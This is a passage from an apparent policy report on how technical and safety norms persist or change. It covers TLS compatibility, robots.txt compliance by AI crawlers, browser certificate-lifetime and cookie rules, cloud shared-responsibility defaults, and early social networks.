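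Unlike the British coal wagons, which survived while the law protected their owners, the export ciphers survived for 15 years after the law that required them had ended, because removing them took work from each server's operator and leaving them in place caused no visible harm. Compatibility, which had preserved SSL's protection for two decades, also preserved these flaws. The major browsers began refusing short keys after the researchers published their findings.

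### How TLS 1.3 got past old equipment

Compatibility also nearly blocked an improvement. TLS 1.2 came out in 2008 and TLS 1.3 in 2018, so for ten years browsers had no newer version number to offer. Many makers of servers, firewalls and traffic-inspection devices had tested their products only against the numbers then in use. The protocol required servers to reply with the best version they supported, but some of this equipment cut off any connection that announced an unfamiliar version number. When browser makers tried drafts of TLS 1.3, too many connections failed for them to release it in that form.

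The designers responded by making TLS 1.3 look like TLS 1.2. A browser's opening message carries the version number for TLS 1.2, and the versions the browser supports appear in a separate list that older equipment ignores. The messages that follow resemble those of two TLS 1.2 machines resuming an earlier session. Imitating TLS 1.2 made the web safer, because TLS 1.3 removed many weak options that earlier versions had kept, but it also permanently fixed the old number in the opening message.

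To keep this from happening again, Google's engineers made the Chrome browser add random, meaningless values to its opening messages. Equipment that rejects anything unfamiliar then fails early, while its maker can still correct it. Similarly, firms that revise other safety norms on a regular schedule, even when nobody has complained, may find them easier to change when they need to.

### A rule that crawlers can ignore

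Martijn Koster, a Dutch software developer, proposed robots.txt in 1994, when crawlers had begun to index the web. Crawlers are programs that automatically visit pages and copy or catalogue them. A site's owner puts a text file at a standard address. The file names a crawler and lists the parts of the site it should avoid, but can't block it. Zyte, which sells web-scraping tools, describes the file's historical status as an informal request in *75% of the web uses robots.txt*. Calvano (2025), in *AI Bots and Robots.txt*, found that 97.4 per cent of the files contain at least one instruction addressed to all crawlers.

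Crawler operators widely respected the convention for decades, probably because they gave up little by doing so. Most site owners wanted search engines to find them, so they closed off few pages that a search engine would have wanted. *Your site, your rules*, a post by Lee and Becker for the network company Cloudflare, describes a 30-year bargain in which crawlers copied pages and sent visitors in return. In the condition for keeping a costly rule, c was close to zero, so even a small wish to stay on good terms with site owners was enough for operators to comply.

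The IETF made robots.txt a formal standard in September 2022, two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The standard recorded existing practice and added no penalty for ignoring it. AI companies then used web pages for new purposes, to train models and to answer questions directly, often without the reader visiting the site.

Many owners responded by adding rules against AI crawlers. According to Calvano, almost 21 per cent of the 1,000 most popular sites had a rule for GPTBot, OpenAI's training crawler, by July 2025. Liu et al. (2025) tracked such rules through archived copies of the web and found that they surged at first, then grew more slowly. News publishers went furthest. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) reports that 60 per cent of reputable news sites barred at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1 per cent of misinformation sites.

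Rules against AI crawlers are still less common than some counts suggest. AnswerIndex's *llms.txt Adoption & AI Crawler Blocking Index* (2026) first reported that 25.2 per cent of leading sites blocked GPTBot in November 2026, then corrected the figure to 16.8 per cent of the 6,368 sites whose robots.txt file it could read. The original count had included sites that refused requests for the file. Under the IETF standard, a crawler may treat such sites as having no restrictions.

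### How often AI companies obey

The most widely quoted figures on compliance with robots.txt come from *State of the Bots*, a series of reports by TollBit, which helps publishers charge AI companies for access. TollBit found that 3.3 per cent of AI bots' requests bypassed robots.txt in the last quarter of 2024 and 13.26 per cent in the second quarter of 2025. Digiday's *In Graphic Detail* reports that the share was 30 per cent by the last quarter of 2025. For ChatGPT-User, the program that fetches a page when somebody asks ChatGPT a question, it was 42 per cent.

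Known Agents' *The Agentic Web Index* gives a very different picture, with bots following robots.txt 98.5 per cent of the time across more than 5,000 websites. TollBit gains commercially if publishers think the file is failing, while Known Agents sells a tool for writing the file and gains if they think it works. But both may be roughly right, because Known Agents counts every kind of bot, including those of search engines. ChatGPT-User makes 3.3 per cent of the bot visits it records. If 42 per cent of those ignored the file, they would amount to 1.4 per cent of all bot visits, or nearly all of the 1.5 per cent that did not comply. On that reading, most crawlers still obey the file and violations are concentrated in a few AI products.

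Two kinds of deception distort all such counts. Some scrapers pose as human visitors, so their violations go unrecorded, while others use the name of a well-known bot, whose operator then gets the blame. Experiments avoid part of the problem. Researchers put three increasingly strict versions of the file on one busy site, for two weeks each, and found that bots were less likely to obey the stricter rules. We would expect this if operators had been obeying the file because they gave up little by doing so.

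Some companies have also openly narrowed the rule. In December 2025 OpenAI removed from its documentation a statement that ChatGPT-User complies with robots.txt, according to PPC Land's *15% of AI page fetchers in Europe reached disallowed URLs, TollBit finds* (2026). In March 2026 Google listed Google-Agent among the fetchers that generally ignore the file. The AI search company Perplexity takes the same position, but Anthropic says that all three of its bots respect robots.txt.

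OpenAI's reason for dropping the rule is that a person asked for the page. This is somewhat persuasive, since ordinary browsers don't consult robots.txt either. Publishers can reply that a person using a browser sees the page and its advertisements, while a person using a chatbot may see only a summary. Either way, two of the largest companies dropped the same rule for the same kind of traffic within four months, as we would expect if the norm rested mainly on imitation. But the norm hasn't failed completely, since OpenAI still tells site owners that they can use the file to block its search crawler, and Anthropic hasn't dropped the rule.

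### Attempts to replace robots.txt

Some proposed remedies let site owners make more specific requests but don't enforce them. The IETF set up a working group in 2025 to agree on a common vocabulary for preferences about AI, so that an owner could permit search but refuse training. Cloudflare's Content Signals already do something similar with an extra line in robots.txt, although Lee and Becker acknowledge that the line only expresses a preference and doesn't block anything. These schemes add to the old file because crawlers already read it. The file's format therefore seems firmly established, even though crawlers are becoming less likely to obey it.

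Separate licensing schemes have hardly spread. IPTC's *AI preferences and opt-out signals*, from the news industry's technical standards body, covers 504 publishers, of which 194 block GPTBot in robots.txt. Only nine use TDMRep, a format for reserving rights under European law, and two have a licence in RSL, a format for stating the terms on which AI companies may use a site's content. Publishers and AI companies are each waiting for the other to adopt these formats, because a format is of little use to either side when few on the other side use it.

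Blocking a crawler at the network level doesn't depend on its cooperation. ITPro's *Cloudflare says AI companies have been scraping content without limits* reports that Cloudflare began offering site owners such controls by default in July 2025, along with a trial of per-crawl charges. *Cloudflare tightens AI crawler controls for publishers* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that Cloudflare moved a year later to charging when AI results use the content. Since 15 September 2026, its default for newly added sites has blocked training crawlers and user-driven agents on pages with advertisements, while allowing search crawlers. Google's main crawler collects pages for both search and training, so Cloudflare now blocks it for customers who have chosen to block training, unless they opt out.

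News publishers who blocked AI crawlers through robots.txt lost about 7 per cent of their weekly traffic within six weeks, according to research from Rutgers and Wharton cited by PPC Land. But more than 20 per cent of web domains use Cloudflare, and a bot that violates sites' stated preferences can lose its trusted status across all of them. This gives AI companies a reason to comply that robots.txt did not. It also lets Cloudflare decide which crawlers can access sites that keep the default settings.

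## Browsers: security rules set by gatekeepers

Nearly everyone reaches the web through one of a few browsers, so browser makers have had power over websites since the 1990s, much as Cloudflare now has over crawlers. They have used it to tighten the rules for website certificates, the digital documents that prove a site's identity, against the wishes of many of the firms that issue them. Yet the leading browser still accepts third-party cookies, which let advertisers follow people from site to site, although a 1997 internet standard required browsers to refuse them.

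### Two browser shakeouts

More than a dozen browsers were competing by 1995. Netscape's Navigator took about 75 per cent of the market within four months of its release and held more than 90 per cent at its height. Microsoft then gave Internet Explorer away with Windows, which nearly every new computer ran. Internet Explorer passed 90 per cent in 2001, and by 2006 Netscape had less than 1 per cent.

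Google released Chrome in September 2008. According to StatCounter, a firm that measures web traffic, Internet Explorer had 65 per cent of desktop use in January 2009 and Chrome had 1.4 per cent, but Chrome was ahead by July 2012. In September 2026 Chrome had 65.6 per cent of all browser use, Apple's Safari 18.7 per cent, Microsoft's Edge 6.3 per cent and Mozilla's Firefox 2.9 per cent. Edge has run on Google's browser engine since 2020.

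Some of the losers' practices outlived them. Netscape's cookies, small pieces of data that a site stores in a visitor's browser, survived for the same reason as its encryption protocol: websites already used them. Internet Explorer's approach to security fared worse when Chrome displaced it. Internet Explorer let web pages install ActiveX controls, programs with wide access to a Windows computer, if the user clicked to approve them. Chrome instead ran each page's code in a sandbox, a confined process with little access to the rest of the machine. Microsoft left ActiveX out of its Edge browser in 2015. South Korean banks had built their online payments around ActiveX, which kept Internet Explorer in use there for years after most people elsewhere had switched browsers.

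### How a browser decides which sites to trust

Encryption alone doesn't show who runs a website. Certificates fill that gap:

1. The site's owner applies to an issuer, also called a certificate authority, which checks that the applicant controls the web address, for example by asking for a particular file to appear there.
2. The issuer signs a certificate that names the address and carries an expiry date.
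3. The visitor's browser checks the address, the date and the signature, which must lead back to an issuer on a list of trusted ones.
4. If any check fails, the visitor sees a full-page warning instead of the site.

Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla each keep a list of trusted certificate issuers and set conditions for staying on it. A site normally shows the same certificate to every visitor, so an issuer needs the approval of all four. If a shop's certificate failed only in Safari, nearly one visitor in five would see a warning, and no shop would buy it. Each browser maker therefore has a veto, and the strictest rule applies to everyone. A browser maker gains little from laxer rules, because few people choose a browser for its list of issuers, and websites can't choose their visitors' browsers.

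The makers' strongest sanction is to take an issuer off the list. In 2011 intruders used the systems of DigiNotar, a Dutch issuer, to make a false certificate for Google, and somebody used it to spy on people in Iran. Browser makers dropped DigiNotar, and it went bankrupt within a month.

Google's engineers responded by designing public logs of certificates. An issuer submits each new certificate to logs that anyone can read and nobody can edit undetected, and gets signed receipts in return. A bank can watch the logs for certificates in its name that it never ordered. Chrome began to require the receipts for all new certificates in April 2018, and Apple followed that October. Firefox didn't require them until 2025, but by then issuers had long been logging their certificates to satisfy Chrome and Apple.

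The logs helped outsiders catch careless issuers. Symantec, one of the largest, had issued certificates for addresses whose owners had never asked for them. In 2017 Google announced that Chrome would phase out trust in all of Symantec's existing certificates. Symantec disputed the scale of the problem, but sold its certificate business to a rival, DigiCert, the same year. In June 2024 Google announced that Chrome would stop trusting new certificates from Entrust, citing a pattern of compliance failures. Mozilla and Apple followed, and Entrust sold its public certificate business to another issuer, Sectigo.

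No court or regulator took part in these decisions. Still, an issuer's size gave it some protection. Browser makers cut off DigiNotar within days, but Google gave Symantec's customers until October 2018 to find another supplier, because cutting Symantec off abruptly would have broken a large part of the web.

### Shorter lives for certificates

The dispute over how long a certificate may last shows most clearly who makes the rules. A certificate records who controlled an address on one day. The address may later change hands, or someone may steal the certificate's secret key. An issuer can revoke a certificate early, but browsers often can't check for revocations quickly or reliably, so expiry is the only safeguard that always works.

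Issuers once sold certificates that lasted up to ten years, according to The SSL Store's *CAB Forum Unlikely To Vote For 1 Year Certificate Ballot*. The limit has since come down in steps:

| Limit applies to new certificates from | Longest permitted life | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 60 months | Issuers and browser makers |
| 2015 | 39 months | Issuers and browser makers |
| March 2018 | 825 days | Issuers and browser makers |
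| September 2020 | 398 days | Apple |
| March 2026 | 200 days | Issuers and browser makers |
| March 2027 | 100 days | Issuers and browser makers |
| March 2029 | 47 days | Issuers and browser makers |

The joint decisions came from the CA/Browser Forum, a voluntary body where issuers and browser makers vote separately. A proposal needs two-thirds of the issuers' votes and more than half of the browser makers' votes, so either group can formally block it.

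In February 2017 the Forum voted on a limit of 398 days. One issuer voted in favour and 24 against, according to the security researcher Scott Helme. Microsoft, voting as a browser maker, also opposed the limit, saying it was too short to be workable. The SSL Store's heading for its discussion of the vote implied that only web browsers can always get what they want.

In 2019 Google again proposed a 398-day limit on certificates. One of its arguments, in the CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC022v2* (2019), was that a mistake could last too long. At the time, an issuer could rely on a check of the applicant that was up to 825 days old and issue a certificate valid for another 825, so a faulty check could do harm for 1,650 days, or about four and a half years. The proposal would have cut this to 796 days. All seven members on the browser side voted for it, but the issuers voted 20 to 11 against.

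In *Ballot SC22*, Bailey (2019) explained Entrust's vote against the proposal, objecting that it addressed hypothetical problems and lacked a comprehensive security analysis. He also cited a DigiCert poll in which 81 per cent of the customers who replied opposed the proposal and 70 per cent had no automatic way of replacing certificates. These were reasonable points. Staff at companies without automation would have to replace by hand, every year, certificates that had lasted more than two years.

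The defeat delayed the limit by less than a year. In February 2020 Apple told the Forum that its devices would reject any certificate issued on or after 1 September and valid for more than 398 days. Entrust (2020) warned its customers that Apple might also stop trusting the issuer of such a certificate. On the Forum's mailing list, Santoni (2020), in *Upcoming limits on trusted certificates*, asked Apple to add this threat to its public announcement. After Apple's Clint Wilson (2020) posted the new limit to a Mozilla mailing list, Mozilla's Wayne Thayer asked whether Mozilla should adopt it too. Mozilla's answer hardly mattered, because no issuer could sell a certificate that failed on every iPhone. By September, Infosecurity Magazine's *TLS Certificates Now Have 398 Day Lifespans* described Apple's limit as a rule for all publicly trusted certificates.

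The same four browser makers had to act together to retire old encryption versions, but Apple could limit certificate lifetimes on its own. Its limit applied only to certificates issued after a set date, so no existing site broke, and issuers had six months to start selling shorter-lived ones.

When Apple proposed a 47-day limit on certificate lifetimes in 2025, the issuers no longer resisted. The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) records 25 issuers and all four browser makers in favour, with no issuers against and five abstaining. Of the issuers that had voted no in 2019, six, including GoDaddy and GlobalSign, now voted yes, and three, including Entrust, abstained. The ballot also cuts to 10 days the period in which an issuer may reuse a check of who controls an address, so a faulty check could do harm for at most 57 days.

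The issuers may have changed their position for at least two reasons. More sites had automated their renewals, and the new schedule gave the rest four years to do so. The issuers had also learned in 2020 that winning a vote didn't protect them. The vote counts don't show how much each reason mattered.

The 200-day limit took effect on 15 March 2026, according to a guide that Hicks updated in November. The issuer SSL.com switched to 198-day certificates four days earlier, as it notes in *398-Day Browser Limit for SSL/TLS Certificates Begins September 1, 2020*.

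By 2029 each site will need about eight new certificates a year instead of one. TWCA, a Taiwanese issuer that abstained, agreed that shorter certificate lifetimes reduce risk but thought going from 100 days to 47 was too drastic. In a statement that Helme reproduces, it warned that sites unable to automate renewal might give up encryption. If many did, the rule would make their visitors less safe.

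In the condition for keeping a costly rule, the cost c was small for the browser makers because issuers and website owners did nearly all the work, while the penalty p for the issuers was as large as their whole certificate business. The makers could therefore keep tightening the rule. Their most obvious motive for doing so is security, since users tend to blame the browser when a false site deceives them.

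### The cookie default that browsers kept

A cookie lets a site recognise a returning browser, which is how an online shop remembers what is in a customer's basket. The browser normally sends a cookie back only to the site that set it. But a news page may include an advertisement that the browser fetches from another company, and that company can set its own cookie, called a third-party cookie. If the company has advertisements on thousands of sites, it can recognise the same browser on all of them and record what the user reads.

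David Kristol, an engineer at Bell Labs, led the small group that wrote the first formal standard for cookies. The group included Lou Montulli, who had designed cookies at Netscape. In *HTTP Cookies* (2001), Kristol writes that in early 1996 the group came to see third-party cookies as a threat to privacy, because people would have no reason to expect a cookie from a company they hadn't chosen to visit. The standard, published in February 1997 as Kristol and Montulli's *HTTP State Management Mechanism*, required browsers to refuse third-party cookies by default, though they could offer an option to accept them.

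Advertising networks protested within weeks. Dwight Merriman of DoubleClick argued that turning the cookies off by default amounted to banning them, because 99 per cent of people would never change the setting. Hedlund (1997), the group's note-taker, replied that it had intended exactly that, unless a user expressly asked for the cookies. Both agreed that most people keep the browser maker's default, so the browser maker effectively decides for them.

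Netscape and Microsoft left third-party cookies on by default, although a standard that one of Netscape's own engineers had helped to write called for them to be off. Netscape did add an option to turn them off. Kristol thought the reason for the default was commercial. Both companies were giving browsers away while selling server software to businesses, and those businesses wanted targeted advertising. The IETF, which had published the standard, couldn't block browsers that ignored it, so the companies faced no penalty.

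Timing may have mattered too. The standard was essentially complete seven months after work began but took another seven to be published. Over those 14 months, advertising networks went from barely existing to being common on the web. Hardly anyone would have lost money if browsers had refused third-party cookies in 1996, but by 1997 whole businesses depended on them. A revised standard kept the same default in 2000, and the main browser makers largely ignored that too.

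In 2001, Internet Explorer 6 by default blocked third-party cookies from companies that didn't send a machine-readable privacy policy. Nobody checked whether the policies were true, so many sites sent whatever text satisfied the browser. Other browsers didn't copy the rule, and Microsoft later dropped it.

Apple and Mozilla went further. By default, Safari accepted cookies only from sites the user had visited, and in 2012 Google paid a $22.5 million penalty to settle US charges that it had misled Safari users about its tracking cookies. Firefox began blocking known trackers' cookies by default in 2019, and Safari began blocking all third-party cookies in March 2020.

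### Google's plan and its reversal

In January 2020 Google announced that Chrome would remove third-party cookies within two years. A set of tools called the Privacy Sandbox would let advertisers target ads without tracking individuals across sites. Digital rights campaigners complained that FLoC, the first of these tools to attract wide attention, would worsen discrimination and predatory targeting, and Google dropped it in early 2022 (Fortune, 2024). Its successor, Topics, had Chrome keep a list of the user's interests and share some of them with advertisers.

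Google postponed the removal to late 2024 and then to early 2025. On 22 July 2024 it abandoned the removal and said it would instead ask every Chrome user whether to keep third-party cookies. On 22 April 2025 it dropped that plan too. That October it retired most of the replacement tools, including Topics. At the start of 2026, 29 years after the standard required browsers to refuse third-party cookies, Chrome still accepted them by default and Google had no plan to change that.

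The same few companies had tightened one rule and left the other alone, partly because the costs fall on different businesses. Issuers and websites bear the cost of shorter certificates, but Google earns most of its revenue from advertising and also runs the systems many other sites use to sell ads. Apple sells devices, and Mozilla has no advertising network of comparable size. Google pays both of them for search traffic, but search ads are based on what somebody has just typed and hardly need third-party cookies.

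A second, non-financial difference is that one certificate has to satisfy every browser, while cookies work browser by browser. Apple could so impose its shorter limit on certificate lifetimes across the web without winning a vote. When Safari blocked third-party cookies, however, advertisers could no longer track Safari's users but kept tracking Chrome's. A single strict gatekeeper can therefore raise the standard for a whole industry only if others must offer one product that meets every gatekeeper's rules.

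### Did regulators block the change?

The rival explanation is that Google wanted to remove third-party cookies and competition regulators stopped it. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) opened an investigation on 8 January 2021, following complaints, according to Slaughter and May's *CMA launches consultation on releasing Google from Privacy Sandbox commitments*. It feared that Google would stop rival advertising firms from tracking users while continuing to do so itself. Fortune attributes the 2022 delay to the CMA and notes that the 2025 date depended on the CMA's approval. The CMA wasn't satisfied with the plan to ask users either, and AdExchanger reported that it wanted Google to update its commitments before going any further. The co-founder of Movement for an Open Web, which had campaigned against the plan, called the outcome a victory in MediaPost's *Google 'Released'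 From CMA Privacy Sandbox Commitments*.

This evidence shows that the CMA slowed Google down, but not that it prohibited the change. In February 2022 it accepted legally binding commitments under which removal could go ahead. The CMA (2022) described its job as overseeing the design and eventual implementation of Google's proposals. Google had to consult other firms, avoid favouring its own advertising business, and limit that business's use of personal data once the cookies had gone. The CMA's involvement also doesn't explain why Chrome accepted third-party cookies before 2021, when no authority was stopping it from refusing them.

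The CMA's concerns, however, weaken the simple explanation that Google kept the cookies because they earned it money. Removing them could have been the profitable choice if it would have hurt Google's rivals more than Google. In 2025, some respondents, including a search aggregator, still thought Google had a commercial incentive to remove the cookies (CMA, 2025).

The most plausible reading combines the two explanations. The commitments barred Google from removing third-party cookies in a way that would have given it an advantage. Removing them on the remaining terms would have cost Google's customers money without favouring Google. In the CMA's tests, publishers earned much less from advertising with the replacement tools than with third-party cookies. Google could still have gone ahead for the sake of privacy, as Apple had, but it chose not to. This is an inference from the terms and the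 timing, and Google's internal reasoning may have been different.

The CMA released Google from its commitments on 17 October 2025, the day Google announced it was retiring the replacement tools. If the commitments had been the only obstacle, Google would have had more reason to keep the tools than to scrap them. Some regulatory constraint remained, though, because the CMA said it might investigate again if Google returned to the plan.

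All fifteen organisations that answered the CMA's consultation opposed the release, and several feared that Google would block third-party cookies after all. Like the owners of Britain's coal wagons, firms that had built their businesses around an old practice wanted an outside authority to keep protecting it. A browser maker that had blocked third-party cookies in 1996 would have faced almost no such opposition.

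## Cloud computing: rules set by contracts, defaults and audits

Cloud computing means renting storage and computing power in a provider's data centres instead of buying machines. In a public cloud, anyone can sign up, and customers share the provider's equipment. Defaults matter here as much as they do for cookies, because a customer who hurries through the set-up can leave private files open to the internet. In the 2010s several large technology firms gave up running public clouds. The rules of the three biggest remaining providers, including those on who is responsible for such mistakes, now apply to most of the market.

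### The shakeout of the 2010s

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, began renting out storage and virtual computers in 2006. Better-known business computing companies followed. HP opened its Helion public cloud in May 2014 and planned to invest $1 billion in it, according to iTnews' *HP to kill off Helion public cloud*, but closed it on 31 January 2016. Verizon told users of two public cloud services to move out by 12 April 2016. Cisco closed its Intercloud in March 2017, and VMware sold its public cloud to the French firm OVH the same year. ChannelE2E, a trade publication, attributed Cisco's exit to its failure to gain ground against Amazon and Microsoft. That fits Klepper's view that size decides who survives, and doesn't suggest that the survivors won on security.

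Constellation Research's *Another Cloud Bites the Dust* (2016) still counted IBM among a "big four" with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. IBM now has about 1 per cent of the market. In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon had 26 per cent, Microsoft 19 per cent and Google 16 per cent, according to the Synergy Research Group figures that Haranas (2026) reports in *Cloud Market Share Q3*. Oracle and Alibaba had 4 per cent each.

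The big three's combined share is 61 per cent, the same as three years earlier, although quarterly spending has risen from $68 billion to $168 billion. New firms are still entering the market, unlike in the tyre industry after 1926. SpaceX, Anthropic and the computing-rental firm CoreWeave have 2 or 3 per cent each. Synergy's chief analyst expects many of the newcomers to struggle to make a profit and some to merge or disappear.

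### Who has to prevent what

The industry's main safety norm is the shared responsibility model, under which the provider secures the infrastructure and the customer secures what it puts there. Stephen Schmidt, then AWS's security chief, told customers in 2012 that Amazon looked after "the security of the hypervisor down to the concrete of the data center". A hypervisor is the software that divides one physical machine among several customers.

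The dividing line depends on the service, as AWS's *Shared Responsibility Model* explains:

| Task | Renting a virtual computer | Storing files in S3, Amazon's storage service |
|---|---|---|
| Guarding the building and maintaining the hardware | Amazon | Amazon |
| Updating the operating system | Customer | Amazon |
| Deciding who may see the data | Customer | Customer |

Amazon's rivals describe much the same split. Microsoft published a paper on shared responsibilities in 2016, Google has its own version, and the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, found published models from IBM, Oracle and Alibaba. The shared name supports the view that the rule spread from Amazon, the market leader, but the providers might well have converged without copying it. SiliconANGLE's *Amazon Web Services Security Chief Explains The Shared Responsibility of Public Cloud* (2012) already described the model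 as "a codification of a very common security practice". The later edition of Microsoft's paper (Simorjay, 2017) cites guidance from the US standards agency NIST and from the payment-card industry. Every provider also benefits from a rule that makes customers responsible for their own settings.

Three kinds of document then made the split harder to change.

Contracts give the shared responsibility model legal force. AWS's *Overview of Security Processes* (2016) describes the model but, according to its notice, creates no commitments, because Amazon's customer agreements determine who is liable. The standard customer agreement requires customers to configure the services properly and protect their own content.

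Audit reports repeat the division of duties between Amazon and its customers. An auditor inspects Amazon's data centres once, and thousands of customers rely on the result instead of doing their own inspections. The report also lists the precautions that customers must take for its conclusions to hold. Audits of AI companies could lock in a division of duties in the same way.

Government procurement adds a third set of rules. FedRAMP, the American programme that approves cloud services for federal agencies, requires each provider to submit a table showing which security controls it handles, which the agency handles and which they share. To change this split, a provider would have to renegotiate contracts, and its customers would have to redo their audits and approvals.

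The split came into question in 2019, after an attacker stole data on about 100 million people from Capital One, an American bank that used AWS. The attacker exploited a badly configured firewall to get temporary passwords from an internal Amazon service, then used them to copy the bank's files. Under the model, this was Capital One's failure, since customers configure their own firewalls. According to SANS, a security training organisation, US senators suggested to the Federal Trade Commission that Amazon shared the blame, because Microsoft and Google had built in protection against this kind of attack and Amazon had not.

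The model survived the breach. In 2020 an American bank regulator fined Capital One $80 million for failing to assess the risks properly before it moved to the cloud. The fine, like the model, put the responsibility on the customer. Amazon released a protection against the attack within months of the breach, but left customers to turn it on. It began requiring the protection only in 2024, on newly introduced types of virtual computer.

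Google has changed the model the most. It promises to work more closely with customers as they secure their systems, an approach it calls "shared fate", but customers must still decide which security controls they need.

The model's persistence is weak evidence of lock-in, as this report defines it for other industries, because providers have had no strong reason to abandon a rule that limits their liability. Customers have more reason to dislike the rule, but hardly any provider offers an alternative.

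### Ten years from a known problem to a safer default

Customers keep files in S3 in containers called buckets. Buckets have always been private by default (InfoQ, 2022), so every leak began with somebody changing a setting. It was easy to expose files by mistake. An access control list, which sets who may open a bucket or a file, offered an option called "authenticated users". Some customers thought this meant their own staff, but it covered anyone with an AWS account.

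In 2013 researchers at the security firm Rapid7 guessed the names of 12,328 buckets and found that 1,951 of them, nearly one in six, were open to the public. Some owners had intended this, for example to host a website's pictures, but many had not, and the researchers found sales records and source code among the files. The leaks became front-page news in 2017, when a contractor to the Republican Party exposed data on 198 million American voters and a Verizon supplier exposed the records of millions of Verizon's telephone customers.

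Amazon responded in steps:

| Date | What Amazon did | What customers still had to do |
|---|---|---|
| July 2017 | Emailed the owners of public buckets | Check and change the settings |
| November 2017 | Marked public buckets clearly in the console, its control website | Notice the mark and act on it |
| February 2018 | Made an automatic check of bucket permissions free | Read the results and act on them |
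| November 2018 | Introduced Block Public Access, a switch that overrides any setting that would make a bucket public | Turn it on, unless they created the bucket in the console |
| April 2023 | Turned the switch on for all new buckets and disabled access control lists | Secure their existing buckets |

The default therefore changed ten years after Rapid7's count and nearly six years after the worst publicity. The technical remedy had existed for more than four of those years. According to AWS's *Advanced Notice* (2022), the switch had been on since 2018 for buckets created by hand in the console, but not for those created by customers' software. Large companies mostly use software. After deciding to change the default, Amazon began the rollout on 5 April 2023 and completed it in every region by the end of the month.

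Compatibility probably explains much of the delay. Under the new default, a script that creates a bucket and then makes it public fails at the second step. Help Net Security's *Amazon S3 to apply security best practices for all new buckets* warned that customers might need to update such scripts, but added that most uses of S3 need no public access. Amazon limited the disruption as Apple had with certificates, by giving several months' notice and applying the rule only to new buckets, so old ones kept their settings.

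No law required the change. *Heads-Up*, the announcement on AWS's blog, described it as putting Amazon's latest security practices into effect automatically. The most likely pressure was on Amazon's reputation, since headlines about leaks named the company even when a customer had caused them. SiliconANGLE had reported in 2012 that Schmidt's worst case was a customer blaming Amazon for the customer's own security practices. The change was also easier to make by 2023, because customers had had four years to get used to the switch. It is unclear how much each factor mattered.

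Amazon made S3 safer without accepting any more responsibility for it. Under the shared responsibility model, a customer who turns off the default protection and leaks a file is as much at fault as before. That may be why the change was possible. Amazon could change a default by itself in three weeks, while changing the formal division of responsibility would have meant changing contracts, audits and procurement rules.

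### The interface that rivals copied

S3's programming interface, the set of commands that programs use to store and fetch files, has proved more durable than the service's default settings. Thousands of companies have written software that sends these commands. If a rival accepts the same commands, customers can switch easily by copying their files across and changing only the address and password in their software.

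Rivals have therefore had good reason to imitate Amazon. HP bought a software company, Eucalyptus, in 2014 to make its own cloud work with Amazon's. Backblaze, a small American storage firm, opened its cloud storage service in 2015 with its own interface, then added that of Amazon's storage service, S3, in 2020. Cloudflare's storage service accepted S3's commands from the start.

The formal alternative, an open standard called the Cloud Data Management Interface, did much worse. The Storage Networking Industry Association, a trade body, published it in 2010, and the International Organization for Standardization adopted it in 2012, but none of the three largest providers took it up. In Arthur's terms, S3 was already too far ahead. Hardly any customer had software that used the formal standard, so a provider gained almost nothing by supporting it.

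OpenStack, free software that any firm could use to run a cloud, had more support. Its backers hoped that many compatible clouds would together provide an alternative to Amazon's. But HP and Cisco had both built clouds on it, and when they retreated, OpenStack lost two of its main corporate supporters in public cloud (Darrow 2016, *HPE and Cisco Moves Hurt OpenStack's Public Cloud Story*). In this case, the shakeout decided which standard won as well as which firms did.

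Netscape's SSL also became a de facto standard because other people's software needed it, but Netscape handed SSL over to the IETF. Amazon still decides what S3's commands are, and rivals must keep up with its changes. Rivals tend to copy the storage commands more fully than Amazon's permissions system, so a customer who moves may have to set up access to the files again and could make mistakes in doing so.

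### Laws to make leaving easier

The European Union has tried to loosen the largest providers' hold through the Data Act, whose rules on switching have applied since 12 September 2025. Providers may require no more than two months' notice from EU customers who want to switch. They must then normally complete the move within 30 days, or within seven months if they can show that 30 days is technically impossible. Infrastructure providers must also help customers get comparable results with the new supplier.

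Providers may charge customers what a switch costs them until 12 January 2027, when switching charges are banned. Customers will still have to pay ordinary service fees and their own migration costs, according to Nordqvist (2026) in *EU cloud switching fees end in January*. Providers may also still charge for moving data between two clouds that a customer uses side by side, and may impose a proportionate penalty for ending a fixed contract early (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). The law firm Greenberg Traurig thinks it is unclear whether customers have a right to end such contracts early.

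A proposed amendment in the Digital Omnibus package would exempt custom-made services under contracts from before September 2025. The exemption would not cover infrastructure, and the ban on charges would still apply. The member states agreed their position on the package in October 2026 but had yet to negotiate with the European Parliament.

The Act has already affected prices. In early 2024, well before they had to, Google, Amazon and Microsoft all stopped charging departing customers worldwide to take out their data. But those fees were never the main obstacle to switching. At Amazon's American list prices, taking a petabyte (about a million gigabytes) out of S3 cost roughly $56,000, about as much as storing it there for two and a half months. Rewriting software that depends on one provider's special features can cost far more. Britain's CMA found in 2025 that fewer than 1 per cent of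 cloud customers switched provider each year.

Market shares do not show that the Act is working either. Amazon's share fell by three percentage points in the year after the switching rules took effect, but the figures are worldwide and the market grew by 55 per cent that year. New spending on AI could explain the whole fall even if no customers switched.

In December 2026 the European Commission turned to a stronger law, designating Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds as gatekeepers under the Digital Markets Act. The designation gives the companies six months to comply with rules on moving data and switching between services, with fines of up to 10 per cent of worldwide turnover if they do not. The Commission found that proprietary technical features made it hard for customers to leave and that investment in AI was reinforcing this. Kirkwood (2026) cautions in *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as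 EU Extends DMA Oversight to Cloud* that few of the Act's provisions suit cloud services.

Easier switching might improve security defaults, since a provider with weak ones would lose customers sooner. It would do less to change the shared responsibility model, because a customer who left Amazon over that model would find much the same terms at Microsoft or Google.

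## Social media: content rules that converged and were reversed

Cloud providers copied Amazon's storage commands because customers' software already used them. Social media companies had no such reason to copy one another's rules about what users may post, since a picture that Facebook bans will still display on Reddit. Their rules nevertheless grew more alike during the 2010s. Companies then reversed several of the shared rules within a few years, but kept the systems that detect known images of child abuse.

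### Who was left

Friendster, founded in 2002, was one of the first social networks. According to Gizmodo, its investors persuaded the founder to turn down a $30 million offer from Google, its pages often failed to load, and it was largely dead by 2006. Many of its users moved to Myspace, which then lost its lead to Facebook. Google launched Google+ in June 2011 after its earlier network, Buzz, had failed (Mental Floss). It closed the consumer version in April 2019, partly because of a data breach (The Daily Star).

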